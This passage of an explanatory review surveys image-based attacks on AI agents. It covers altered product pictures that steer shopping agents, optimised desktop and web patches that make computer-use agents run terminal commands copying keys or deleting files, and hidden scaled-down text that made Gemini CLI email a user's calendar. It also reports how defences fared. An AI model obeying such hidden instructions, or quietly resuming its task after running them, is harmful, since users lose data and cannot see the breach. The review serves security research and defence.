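A larger picture also gives the attacker more pixels to alter. In a separate test on pages with four equally sized pictures, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the altered picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. This may partly explain the weaker results on home-service sites, which often use small thumbnails. Requests on these sites also tend to depend on written details, such as a babysitter's experience.

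Han and colleagues then tested pictures optimised on one model against other models. Within a model family, where the versions mostly share an image encoder, the attacks succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time, so upgrading to the next version of the same model would offer little protection. Across families, the success rate was only 4.5% to 23.8%, although the altered pictures still raised the probability that each new model assigned to the attacker's command. Zhang and colleagues had found no successful transfers between LLaVA and the Qwen2-VL family.

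Each of these pictures was optimised on a single model, and optimising on several can considerably improve transfer to other models. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, altered the picture of an expensive product so that agents would choose it over a cheap one despite an instruction about price. They tested 200 shopping screenshots with two products each, mostly at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With access to the weights, the attack succeeded 82% and 79% of the time on two phone agents. Pictures optimised on one open model worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 13%, 11% and 9% of cases, similar to WebMirage's transfer across model families. Optimising on two open models raised these rates to 41%, 39% and 35%. With unaltered pictures, agents chose the expensive product only 2% of the time.

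Qian and Kang's test was easier for the attacker than a real shop would be, in that the attacker knew the page layout and the model only had to answer once, with the coordinates of a click. Still, their result suggests that the low transfer rates in WebMirage are not an upper limit.

### What the countermeasures cost

Han and colleagues tested defences that alter the pictures and defences that monitor the agent. The table lists accuracy, which is how often the agent completed its task when there was no attack, and the attack success rate. Accuracy is 100% without a defence because the test set contains only tasks that the agents had completed. The last row covers SeeAct's shopping tasks, where the attack had succeeded 93.8% of the time without a defence.

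| Countermeasure | Accuracy without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel, which looks for injected text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency check, which compares captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard, which rates the risk of an action | 100% | 91.9% |
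| Random element identifiers | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The monitoring tools failed mainly because they are designed to detect other kinds of attack. WebMirage inserts no text, doesn't depend on captions, and leads to an ordinary click on an ordinary product. The consistency check nearly eliminated the captioner attack in the earlier study but lowered WebMirage's success by only 1.4 points. General filters are also limited against an attacker who knows how they work.

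Random identifiers reduced attack success mostly by making the agent worse at its tasks. This defence replaces a simple label such as "A" with a new six-character code at every step, so an attacker can't train the picture to make the model output it. But the models could hardly use the codes either. Attack success fell by 88% and accuracy by 84%, relative to their original values. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack still succeeded slightly more often (11.8%) than the agent completed a clean task (10.8%). Han and colleagues suggest training models to handle such codes, but nobody knows whether the protection would survive that training.

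Strong noise had a similar problem. It halved attack success but also made the agent fail about two-fifths of its tasks. Blur was the only picture treatment that did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered attack success by less than ten points. The attacker's pictures appear to have been prepared without accounting for these treatments, so an attacker who included them in the optimisation might succeed more often.

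Qian and Kang had more success with a defence in which the agent verifies its choice before acting and uses image encoders trained to resist perturbations. This cut their attack's success rate to below 10%, again with some loss of accuracy. The agent can verify a price, but it has nothing definite to check when several products satisfy the request equally well.

### Why one attack has two very different scores

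VWA-Adv had a 67% success rate in the study by Wu and colleagues but averaged about 12% in the one by Han and colleagues, with practically the same pixel budget. New page layouts can't explain the 12%, because it was measured on familiar pages, but they did lower VWA-Adv's success rate further on the public sites, to between 0% and 5.5%.

Much of the difference probably comes from the model that reads the captions, since a captioner attack can't achieve much if that model doesn't act on them. The 67% applies to GPT-4V, and the same attack succeeded less than half as often against GPT-4o. Han and colleagues kept the captioner in VisualWebArena but used CogVLM as the main model, and success was about 9%. CogVLM also rarely followed instructions written directly into the page. EIA worked in only 5% to 10% of cases there, while GPT-4o followed Wu and colleagues' injected text in 40%.

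SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so Han and colleagues changed VWA-Adv to make the model's written reasoning favour the attacker's product, without optimising the click that followed. The modified attack still steers an intermediate text, but without the captioner that had made the original attack so strong.

The studies also measured success differently. Wu and colleagues counted success on any of their 200 goals, including a false answer about a product's colour, whereas Han and colleagues required a click on a particular element. Clicks are the better measure of unauthorised actions because an agent may describe a product wrongly and still choose the right one. But the 17.4% for the best earlier attack comes from adapted versions tested on open models at a task they weren't designed for, so it doesn't replace the earlier 67%. WebMirage's 91.9% isn't an improvement on the 67% either,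 because WebMirage had full access to the model that chose the click.

### Current closed models

Neither study measured how often an altered picture would make a current closed model click on the wrong product. Wu and colleagues attacked closed models from 2023 and 2024, the newest being GPT-4o. Han and colleagues used only open models, most of them small and several from 2024 or earlier, and left out agents that click on screen coordinates instead of choosing from a list of elements. Many agents that control a whole computer click on coordinates, and a wrong click by one of these agents can lead to a terminal command.

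Newer closed models still misread altered pictures. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, perturbed 1,000 pictures by up to 16/255 so that five open models would represent each one like a different, chosen picture. In August 2026 they submitted the altered pictures to three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On average, the models gave 66.7% of these pictures a description that GPT-4o rated similar enough to that of the chosen picture. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports comparable rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

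Jia and colleagues gave each model a single picture to describe, with no surrounding page, price or competing product, and nothing to click on. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the CLIP attack changed 38% of GPT-4o's captions but achieved only 10% of the attacker's goals when the picture was part of a screenshot. Newer models may read small pictures better, which could help the customer or the attacker, so the ratio between those two figures is a poor guide to current results.

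Researchers could measure how many of the wrong descriptions lead to wrong clicks by running optimised product pictures through the procedure used in *ANGLER* (2026). *ANGLER* runs GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in VisualWebArena's agent software, restores the site before each run and has a verifier confirm whether an attack succeeded. In its own tests, another language model proposes and adapts the attacks.

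## Computer-use agents and image patches

A computer-use agent works on the whole desktop, so its screenshots include anything visible there. An attacker can publish an image as a wallpaper, a picture in a social media post, an advertisement or an illustration in a web tutorial, then wait for someone's agent to take a screenshot with that image in view. Many of these agents can type into a terminal or run short programs, so the attacker can try to make the model write a command rather than just click on the wrong product.

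### Patches that produce a whole program

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested such images, which they call malicious image patches (MIPs), in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment for agents that control a Windows computer. A screen parser first finds the text, icons and pictures in the screenshot, draws numbered boxes around them and describes them in a text list. A VLM then receives the annotated screenshot, the list, the user's request and notes on earlier steps, and writes a short Python program. The software runs the program, which can move the mouse, type or open applications. The standard prompt includes an instruction to take no more than one action per step, but the software also accepts programs with several actions.

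The parser complicates the attack because gradients can't pass through it. Aichberger and colleagues therefore ran the parser first and optimised the patch on the annotated screenshot. This works only if the parser's boxes stay the same, so they chose an area without boxes and checked regularly that the perturbation hadn't made the parser add one, which it never did. The software also shrinks the screenshot before the model receives it, so they included an approximation of the resizing in the gradient calculation. They rounded the pixel values to whole numbers after every optimisation step so that saving the image couldn't undo the attack.

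On the desktop, the patch was a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in the middle of the wallpaper, covering about one-seventh of the screenshot. In the other setting, it was a slightly smaller picture in a post on Bluesky, a social media site. The perturbation budget was 25/255, but on the wallpaper it shrank towards the corners of the patch to hide the edges, and averaged about 3/255.

Aichberger and colleagues chose two target programs. One, 33 tokens long, opens a terminal and fills the computer's memory with junk. The other, 52 tokens long, opens a pornographic website. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the model's output matched the whole program exactly. An attacker could instead steer the model towards a harmful goal and let it work out the steps, but the researchers found that a misled agent often couldn't write a working program.

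The optimisation stopped once every target token had a probability above 99%. At that level, the model writes the program every time if the software always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, the guaranteed chance of writing the whole program is only 72% for the shorter program and 59% for the longer one.

### New requests, new screens and new models

Aichberger and colleagues first optimised each patch for a single request on a single screenshot, and every attempt succeeded. With 12 new requests on the same screenshot, the patches worked in 57% to 100% of cases when the software picked the most probable token, and in 31% to 66% when it sampled. They never worked with the original request on a different screenshot. Moving the desktop icons or changing the other posts in the feed was enough to make them fail.

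Next, they optimised each patch on all combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. This took 20,000 steps on the desktop instead of 600, and 28,000 on Bluesky instead of 3,000. The table gives the success rates in per cent. The first figure in each cell is for choosing the most probable token and the second is for random sampling.

| Setting and target program | Requests and screens used in training | New requests and screens | New requests and screens, different parser |
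|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper, fill the memory | 100 / 93 | 100 / 89 | 59 / 36 |
| Wallpaper, open the website | 100 / 93 | 100 / 90 | 40 / 24 |
| Post, fill the memory | 100 / 90 | 100 / 75 | 62 / 29 |
| Post, open the website | 100 / 92 | 100 / 84 | 98 / 71 |

A different parser changes both the numbered boxes and the list of screen elements, which is part of the text input. The patches were not trained on this parser, but they still worked in at least 40% of cases when the model always picked the most probable token. Training on several parsers would probably raise these rates.

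An agent often encounters a hostile image only after several steps of work. The researchers asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky and let it navigate there on its own, which took one to ten steps. They then placed the patch in screenshots of the site. When the model always chose the most probable token, it wrote the memory-filling program on all the screenshots used in training and on 67% of the new ones. It wrote the website program on 61% of the training screenshots and 42% of the new ones. These success rates were lower than at the start of a task, but the record of earlier steps didn't stop the attack.

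The attack was much less robust to a change of model. The main tests used the 11-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. Aichberger and colleagues also optimised one patch on three models from that series at once, which took about 74,000 steps. The patch worked on each of the three in at least 93% of cases with new requests and screens, even with random sampling. It never worked on the fourth model in the series, although that model was the base version of one of the three. Altered product pictures had transferred well between models in the same family, perhaps because choosing a product requires far fewer exact tokens than writing a program.

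The attacker therefore has to know, or guess, which model the victim's agent runs. Aichberger confirmed this limit to the magazine Scientific American. According to its article *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, nobody had yet reported such an attack outside an experiment. The researchers also describe a possible "worm", an image that makes an agent repost it so that other users' agents encounter it, but they didn't test one. Based on their results, it would spread only among agents that run the models it was optimised for.

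### From target text to a change on the machine

Aichberger and colleagues measured what the model wrote and assumed that the software would carry it out. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed the attack until a file or service on the machine changed. They placed patches on two kinds of web page that they controlled: a software project page on GitHub Pages and a local copy of a page from CSDN, a Chinese platform for developers. Each patch measured 700 by 500 pixels, stayed in a fixed place and could change each pixel value by up to about 32 grey levels.

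The experiment combined 15 attacker objectives with the two pages and four ordinary user tasks, giving 120 runs for each of five open models and 600 in total. Five objectives concerned confidentiality, such as copying the user's private key into a folder chosen by the attacker. Five concerned integrity, such as adding a line to a settings file, and five concerned availability, such as deleting a directory of course notes or stopping a network service. The copied secrets stayed on the test machine, so achieving a confidentiality objective was only a step towards theft.

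The attacker had full access to each model and optimised the patches on the same model that the agent would use. Liu and colleagues then measured success at three stages:

1. Target text: the model's response contains the complete string that the attacker wanted.
2. Parsed action: the agent's software recognises the intended action, which means opening a terminal and then entering the command.
3. Environment change: a script finds the intended effect on the machine at the end of the run, such as a copied key or a missing directory.

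| Model | Target text | Parsed action | Environment change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Of the 600 runs, 507 produced the target text, 282 produced a parsed action and 122 (20.3%) produced the change on the machine. About 44% of the target texts did not lead to a parsed action, and about 57% of the parsed actions did not lead to the change, so fewer than one in four target texts ended in the change. The overall rate depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 changes. The other four models together produced 55 in 480 runs, or 11.5%.

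UI-TARS-1.5-7B would look like the most vulnerable of the five models in a study that measured only text output, but no attack on it changed the machine. Small differences between models are less meaningful, because Liu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and eight of the 120 runs on each model share the same objective, so those runs aren't fully independent.

The 100% rates for MIPs correspond more closely to the text stage here than to the final stage. They may fall less at the parsing stage, because Aichberger and colleagues required the entire output to be a program in the agent's own format. *AgentHijack* counted a response as target text even if the model surrounded the command with an explanation that the parser couldn't use. Its agent also had to open a terminal before entering the command, whereas a MIP's target program contains all its steps at once.

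### Where the attacks failed

Liu and colleagues examined the records of failed runs and found that each model tended to fail differently. Aguvis-7B often produced explanations, incomplete commands or malformed fragments instead of a usable action. EvoCUA-8B kept inspecting the page without acting. The two Qwen models sometimes dropped the attacker's command and returned to the user's task. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the target text reliably from a single screenshot, but clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions when it had to take several steps.

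A parsed command could still fail if the agent typed it into the wrong window, carried out the steps in the wrong order or lacked the necessary permissions. These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading the records. Liu and colleagues didn't remove one cause at a time to measure how much each contributed.

The move from saved screenshots to a live page is another cause. The browser redraws the page, crops it to the window and may shift the layout slightly, and image compression can also alter the pixels. The paper doesn't make clear how much of the first drop this explains, because it describes the text stage in some places as a test on saved screenshots and in others as part of every live run. If the text figures come from saved screenshots, the fall from 84.5% to 47.0% includes both the effect of the live page and losses at the parser.

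The 0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B is weak evidence that it resists attack. An agent that clicks in the wrong places while following an attacker's command may do the same while following its user's. Liu and colleagues recorded whether the agents completed their ordinary tasks as a separate check, but did not compare this with the attack results. A more capable agent with the same weakness at the text stage might carry out the command.

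An attacker can also optimise for the action instead of the text. Liu and colleagues used the target text as a substitute because gradients can't pass through the parser. For agents that write a click as coordinates, Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, avoid the problem by building the parser's arithmetic into the loss. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, an error of one in the hundreds digit moves the click by 100 units, which probably puts it on a different button. The same error in the last digit moves it by one unit and rarely matters. Their targeted attack therefore minimises

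−Σ aⱼ log P(dⱼ) / Σ aⱼ

where dⱼ is a digit of the target coordinates, P(dⱼ) is the probability the model gives it, and aⱼ is 100, 10 or 1 according to its place.

The tests used two open models, with full access to the weights and a perturbation budget of 16/255 over the whole screenshot. The attack moved the click onto the attacker's chosen element in 44.9% and 62.7% of 896 tasks. The best of the other methods, which didn't use place values, reached 13.1% and 15.6%. In one example, a click meant for the quantity field landed on the checkout button.

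Ran and Zhao calculated where each click would land but didn't carry out the clicks in running software. Their weighting also wouldn't help with a terminal command, since a wrong last character can spoil a command as much as a wrong first one. But their result suggests that some of the loss between text and action comes from what the attacker chose to optimise, and that better attacks could reduce it.

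### Moving the patch

In a control experiment, Liu and colleagues placed an optimised patch at its original position and at eight positions around it. The model wrote the target text in 11 of 12 tries with the patch at its original position, and in none of 96 tries across the other eight. Patches of random noise didn't reliably produce the target text, and pieces of ordinary screenshots didn't trigger the attack. The effect depended on both the optimised pixels and their exact position.

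This protects a user if the attacker can't predict where the image will appear, as with a post that moves when the user scrolls. A wallpaper's position is easier to predict because it is the same on all screens with the same resolution, although open windows may cover it. An attacker who owns a web page also controls its layout, but not the size of the visitor's window.

The two studies' training methods suggest that much of this fragility comes from how the attacker prepares the patch. Aichberger and colleagues' patches, tested on the same model, failed on every new screenshot after training on one but succeeded on all of them after training on 12, at least when the software picked the most probable token. The training varied the requests, icons and surrounding posts, and the finished patches still worked when these changed.

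The MIP study didn't vary the patch's position. The icons never covered the wallpaper patch, and the post with the patch always came first in the feed. Scientific American reported that the attack worked as long as the patch was somewhere in the screenshot, which is a broader claim than these experiments support. Zhang and colleagues criticise the study for keeping the position fixed and changing the surroundings only slightly.

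Liu and colleagues trained on several screenshots and several wordings of the request, but they too kept the patch in one place. That training did not reward a patch for working elsewhere, so the 96 failures are little evidence of how a patch trained in varied positions would perform. Han and colleagues moved their product pictures around during optimisation, and those pictures mostly kept working in new positions. The same may be true of screen resolution. In *MIRAGE*, a separate study of altered advertisements and product images, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) report lower success at other resolutions and suggest resizing and cropping the images at random during training.

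Making a patch tolerate movement probably still makes the attack harder. Training on 12 requests and screenshots took about 33 times as many steps on the desktop as training on one. Zhang and colleagues' method, which also varied the position, made models write an exact command in half of cases at best, even with a generous budget. Han and colleagues' much higher rates were for clicks, which need fewer exact tokens. Neither *MIP against Agent* nor *AgentHijack* tested a movable patch that triggers a terminal command. Its success rate could be well below those for fixed patches and still be high enough to cause harm, so the 0 in 96 result isn't a reliable safety margin for operators.

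Running a model that the attacker didn't train on seems to offer better protection, because the malicious image patch optimised on three models never worked on the fourth. But it worked on all three models it was optimised on, and an attacker can optimise a patch on the most widely used open models.

### A completed task and a copied file

In one successful run, the user had asked for help installing tmux, a program for managing terminal sessions. After the agent took a screenshot of the page with the patch, it opened a terminal, entered the attacker's command and copied the target file into the attacker's folder. A script confirmed the copy was there. The agent then returned to installing tmux. Liu and colleagues say some other successful runs followed the same pattern, but don't say how many.

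The patch hadn't been optimised to make the agent resume its task after running the attacker's command. An agent can do so anyway, probably because it receives the user's request again at every turn. In the 2023 attack on LLaMA Adapter, Fu and colleagues needed an extra term in the loss to make the model answer the user normally before it wrote the attacker's tool call.

A user who checks only whether tmux is installed would see nothing wrong, and the run would count as a success on a benchmark that measures only task completion. The evidence of the attack is in the record of the agent's actions and in the attacker's folder. An open terminal window wouldn't necessarily look suspicious, because all four user tasks in the main experiment required one. For the same reason, blocking the terminal instead of checking individual commands would have stopped the user's work along with the attack.

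## Gemini CLI and images that change when shrunk

The attackers who planted commands in wallpapers and web pages needed the weights of the model they attacked. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models secret, but in August 2025 security researchers demonstrated an attack that didn't need them. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes how they made Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, email a user's calendar data to an attacker. They hid written instructions in a picture so that the text appeared only when the software shrank the picture. The model read the text correctly and followed the instructions.

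### What survives when an image shrinks

Many products shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. Reducing an image from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 turns each four-by-four block of pixels into one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other fifteen, as *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates. The model therefore sees only 65,536 of the original 1,048,576 pixels, about 6%.

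Suppose the picture has a dark area at grey level 20. The attacker turns the one surviving pixel in each block white, except where the letters of a message should go. The shrunken area shows dark letters on a white background. At full size, a viewer sees a dark area with fine white dots, and its average brightness rises only from 20 to about 35.

Other methods combine several pixels. Bilinear scaling uses the four nearest to each sampling point, and bicubic scaling uses the nearest sixteen. In a block of sixteen, bicubic scaling gives each of the four middle pixels about a third of the total weight and the outer twelve very little, some of it negative. Area scaling gives all sixteen the same weight. The table shows the fewest pixels an attacker must change to turn one pixel of the shrunken image white in this example, if the software doesn't smooth the picture first.

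| Scaling method | Pixels changed per block | Average brightness of the block at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 of 16 | 35 |
| Bicubic | 3 or 4 of 16, depending on the version | 62 with three pixels changed, 66 with four |
| Bilinear | 4 of 16 | 79 |
| Area | 16 of 16 | 255 |

Area scaling sets each pixel in the shrunken image to the average of its block in the original, so the model receives roughly what a person would see from a distance. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) identifies unequal treatment of pixels as the root cause of these attacks and area scaling as a way to prevent them.

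The idea is older than assistants that call tools. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) set out the conditions for a picture that means one thing to people and another once shrunk. *Decamouflage* (2020) credits Xiao and colleagues with demonstrating a practical attack on the scaling functions in widely used deep-learning software. If S is the original picture, T the picture the model should receive and Δ the attacker's change, the attacker has to

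minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

Unlike the search for an ordinary adversarial example, the formula doesn't involve a model, so an attacker who knows the scaling method can prepare the image without gradients from the network.

Trail of Bits and *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) both cite Quiring and colleagues for a detailed analysis of the cause. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* likewise traces the Gemini demonstration to a 2020 paper from the Technical University of Braunschweig. Early scaling attacks changed the label a classifier assigned or hid altered examples in its training data. Hidden text became useful to attackers once models could read images and follow instructions. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* that image input opened a new set of routes for prompt injection.

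### From the picture to the calendar

Trail of Bits connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets software act in a user's other apps. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a separate program, called a server, to offer tools to a model.

The researchers first had to work out how each product shrank its images. They ran test patterns through different scaling methods and compared the distortions, which usually identified the method. For bicubic scaling, they chose a picture with large dark areas and calculated pixel changes that would turn the background red after shrinking. The parts that formed letters stayed nearly unchanged, so they looked black against the red.

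In the demonstration, the user uploads the picture to Gemini CLI, which shows no preview of the shrunken version. The model receives that version and reads the hidden text. According to BGR's *Security Researchers Hacked Google Calendar Using AI And Hidden Text In Images*, the text is an instruction to check the calendar and email any upcoming events to the researchers. The model calls Zapier's tools, which fetch the entries from Google Calendar and send them. Gemini CLI runs all of these calls without user confirmation.

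The user had allowed the assistant to send email, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't have stopped the theft. Trail of Bits published a video but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

The researchers also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, running a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
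- Gemini's programming interface, used through a command-line tool called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Trail of Bits describes the full attack, from image to stolen data, only for Gemini CLI. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one, so a user who checked the screen would have seen nothing wrong.

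### Whether automatic approval was the default

The theft depended on a setting called "trust", which makes Gemini CLI run a server's tools without asking. Trail of Bits says that it used the default configuration for Zapier's server and that this configuration turned the setting on. Google's Gemini CLI documentation lists "trust" as off by default, as does a copy from November 2025, three months after the demonstration.

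Both accounts can be true, because they concern different defaults. Gemini CLI asks for confirmation if the settings file doesn't mention "trust". But people often connect a server by pasting in a ready-made configuration, and Zapier's apparently included the setting. That wouldn't have been unusual, since one of the examples in Google's own documentation still turns "trust" on. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) proposed removing the setting from the example for its own server because it was unnecessary. A user who pasted in such an example could have switched off every confirmation without deciding to.

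Users can also reach the same state through the confirmation prompt, which offers an option to always allow a server. Choosing it for a harmless call also approves later harmful calls to that server.

The set-up command that Zapier now publishes doesn't turn "trust" on, so anyone who follows it should get confirmation prompts. Google also offers a control for whole folders. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, in a folder the user hasn't marked as trusted, the program always asks before running a tool and doesn't connect to MCP servers. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a fix for a different flaw, in which the mode that approves all calls automatically ignored the user's list of permitted tools. All these measures affect when a tool may run, but they don't change how images are scaled.

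Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Google would stop serving Gemini CLI to free, Pro and Ultra users on 18 June 2026 and move them to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Business customers and holders of paid access keys can still use Gemini CLI.

### How far the picture has to shrink

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer models read text hidden this way. They used an image generator to work the letters into textured scenes, such as woven fabric or dense leaves, instead of altering selected pixels. They trained the generator on pictures whose message an open model missed at 512 by 512 pixels but read at 64 by 64.

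They then tested 300 new pictures on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. A picture counted as a success only if the model missed the message at full size and recovered it from the small version.

| Size after shrinking | Share of the original pixel count | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
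| 128 × 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 19.1% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 43.1% | 5.60% |

Individual models ranged from 54% to 63% at the smallest size. Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test and don't claim that deployed products shrink images so much. The success rates at 224 and 336 pixels, which are common input sizes for image encoders, suggest that this version of the attack would rarely work in practice. It also wasn't matched to any product's scaling method, as the Trail of Bits pictures were. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, report a success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash for a method that adapts its pictures, compared with 32.1% for fixed ones. (An unrelated attack on web agents has the same name.)

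When Zhao and colleagues placed their pictures in web pages for agents to use, the agents noticed more of the hidden instructions but did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases. In the Gemini demonstration, the agent followed the hidden instructions at least once, but without a success rate nobody can say whether the attack works reliably.

### What the researchers recommend

Trail of Bits recommends that products stop shrinking images and limit upload size instead. If a product must transform an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive, even in command-line tools. The company considers general protection against prompt injection the strongest defence, and in particular wants explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call.

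It advises against simply switching to a less vulnerable scaling method, since attackers aren't limited to the three it studied. The earlier *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), however, found that only some of the methods in popular machine-learning software were vulnerable by default, and described the attacks as easy to detect and defeat. That is probably right for attacks on selected pixels, because area scaling removes the unequal weights they exploit. Area scaling may be less effective against Zhao and colleagues' pictures, because averaging preserves the broad light and dark areas that form the letters.

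Zhao and colleagues found that general-purpose image treatments gave little protection. Their detector, ScaleGuard, checks whether a picture's meaning stays consistent across several sizes. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker had one round to adapt to it, ScaleGuard cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, though a real attacker could adapt for longer. It did not reject any of the clean pictures in the test.

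A preview would have let users see the red and black text in the Gemini demonstration. A preview helps less when an agent collects images by itself, because nobody is there to look at it.

### Whether this is an adversarial example

The attack deceived the user, who uploaded what looked like an ordinary picture. Gemini read its input correctly, so the picture was not an adversarial example, which makes a model misread its input.

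The answer is less clear for the older attacks on classifiers. If a picture of a sheep shrinks to a picture of a wolf and the classifier labels it "wolf", the network is right about the image it received, but the system as a whole has mislabelled the user's picture. The picture is an adversarial example only if "the model" includes the scaling step. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* points out that such attacks would succeed even on networks robust to adversarial examples.

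The Gemini attack is best described as prompt injection hidden by an image-scaling attack. Its pixel changes were optimised, as in evasion, but against the fixed and fairly simple arithmetic that shrinks the image. The model then followed a readable instruction. Training the network to resist perturbations therefore wouldn't help, and a model that reads small text better would be easier to attack.

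The usual perturbation budget doesn't capture the attack either. In the example with the dark area, each altered pixel changes by 235 grey levels, about 29 times the 8 levels allowed by a budget of 8/255, but 94% of the pixels don't change.

### Text too faint for people to see

An attacker can also hide text from people without scaling, by making it very faint. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source agents that operate an Android phone from a computer. These agents take screenshots through a connection meant for software developers and send them to a VLM, which chooses the next tap or text entry. A malicious app with permission to draw over other apps can cover the screen with a transparent window containing text at 2% to 5% opacity. According to earlier work cited in the paper, people typically can't see text below about 5% opacity.

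All six models tested read text at 2% opacity in at least 18 of 20 trials, according to The Hacker News. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it every time. AutoGLM-Phone, a smaller model, scored lowest, with 18. With only 20 trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The trials measured whether the models could read the text, not whether they would obey it. Zhang and colleagues treat the wording of a persuasive instruction as a separate problem.

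White text at 2% opacity changes a black background by about five grey levels, which is within the 8/255 limit used in many image attacks. The change is small enough for an adversarial example, but the attacker doesn't need to optimise anything, and the model again reads the text correctly. The preview that Trail of Bits recommends wouldn't help, because the letters would be just as faint there and the user would miss them. Increasing the contrast of screenshots before they reach the model could make hidden text easier to find, but The Hacker News calls this only a partial measure.

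Attackers can also hide text in parts of a screenshot that a phone's screen doesn't show. The screenshot is a full rectangle, but the screen has rounded corners and holes for cameras. Users can't see text in these areas at any contrast, but all five agents read it. One corner of a Pixel 4 hides a strip about 78 pixels wide, which is enough for a short command.

Zhang and colleagues also had a malicious app repaint the screenshot file before the agent collected it. This worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of four of the five agents. Four agents also passed text written by the model to the command line of the computer that controlled the phone. They didn't check the text properly, so a crafted string could run a program on that computer. Such a string opened the calculator in all 20 trials on each of the four.

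These attacks need much more preparation than the one on Gemini CLI. The victim must have installed the malicious app and switched on the developer connection, and the agent must be working at the time. The study didn't cover phone makers' built-in assistants. Zhang and colleagues also suggest hiding text in the colour information of a picture sent through a messaging app, which would require no malicious app, but they didn't measure this.

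An attacker can reach coding assistants without installing anything. IT-Online reported in 2026 that the security company DeepKeep had hidden near-invisible text in images in a public code repository. When a developer asked an assistant to add a simple information page to a website, using the repository as a reference, the assistant also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker could use. DeepKeep said GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible. The report includes no success rates. In it, DeepKeep's technology chief argues that AI systems need purpose-built security.

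### Evidence of use outside tests

Everything described so far in this section happened in tests. TechRadar's article is about the Trail of Bits demonstration, although its headline says that hackers are now hiding malware in images. In 2025, Gigarefurb's *Hackers can hide AI prompt injection attacks in resized images* found no evidence that anyone was exploiting the scaling method. It also noted that the attacker has to tailor the picture to one system, which is a lot of work for a small amount of personal data. In July 2026, Zhang told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of its techniques being used outside a controlled setting.

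Criminals alter pictures to get past classifiers, as the samples from a commercial phishing detector showed. But those pictures were meant to fool a filter and didn't cause an agent to call a tool.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents, but this doesn't show that they hide the instructions in images. Text in an email or web page is easier to produce than a picture matched to one product's scaling method, so criminals may have little reason to use pictures while text still works.

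The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A victim of the Gemini attack would have seen a normal picture and no confirmation prompt, and might never have connected the picture with an email sent from their account. Researchers who find such flaws can also struggle to report them. The Hacker News found no published security policy for any of the five Android agents, and Zhang's team had received no reply from the maintainers it contacted.

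## Robust training and certified classifiers

Previews and confirmation prompts don't make a model less sensitive to changes of a few grey levels. Adversarial training is meant to reduce this sensitivity by training the model on images altered to fool it. Certification is meant to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output.

### One step of adversarial training

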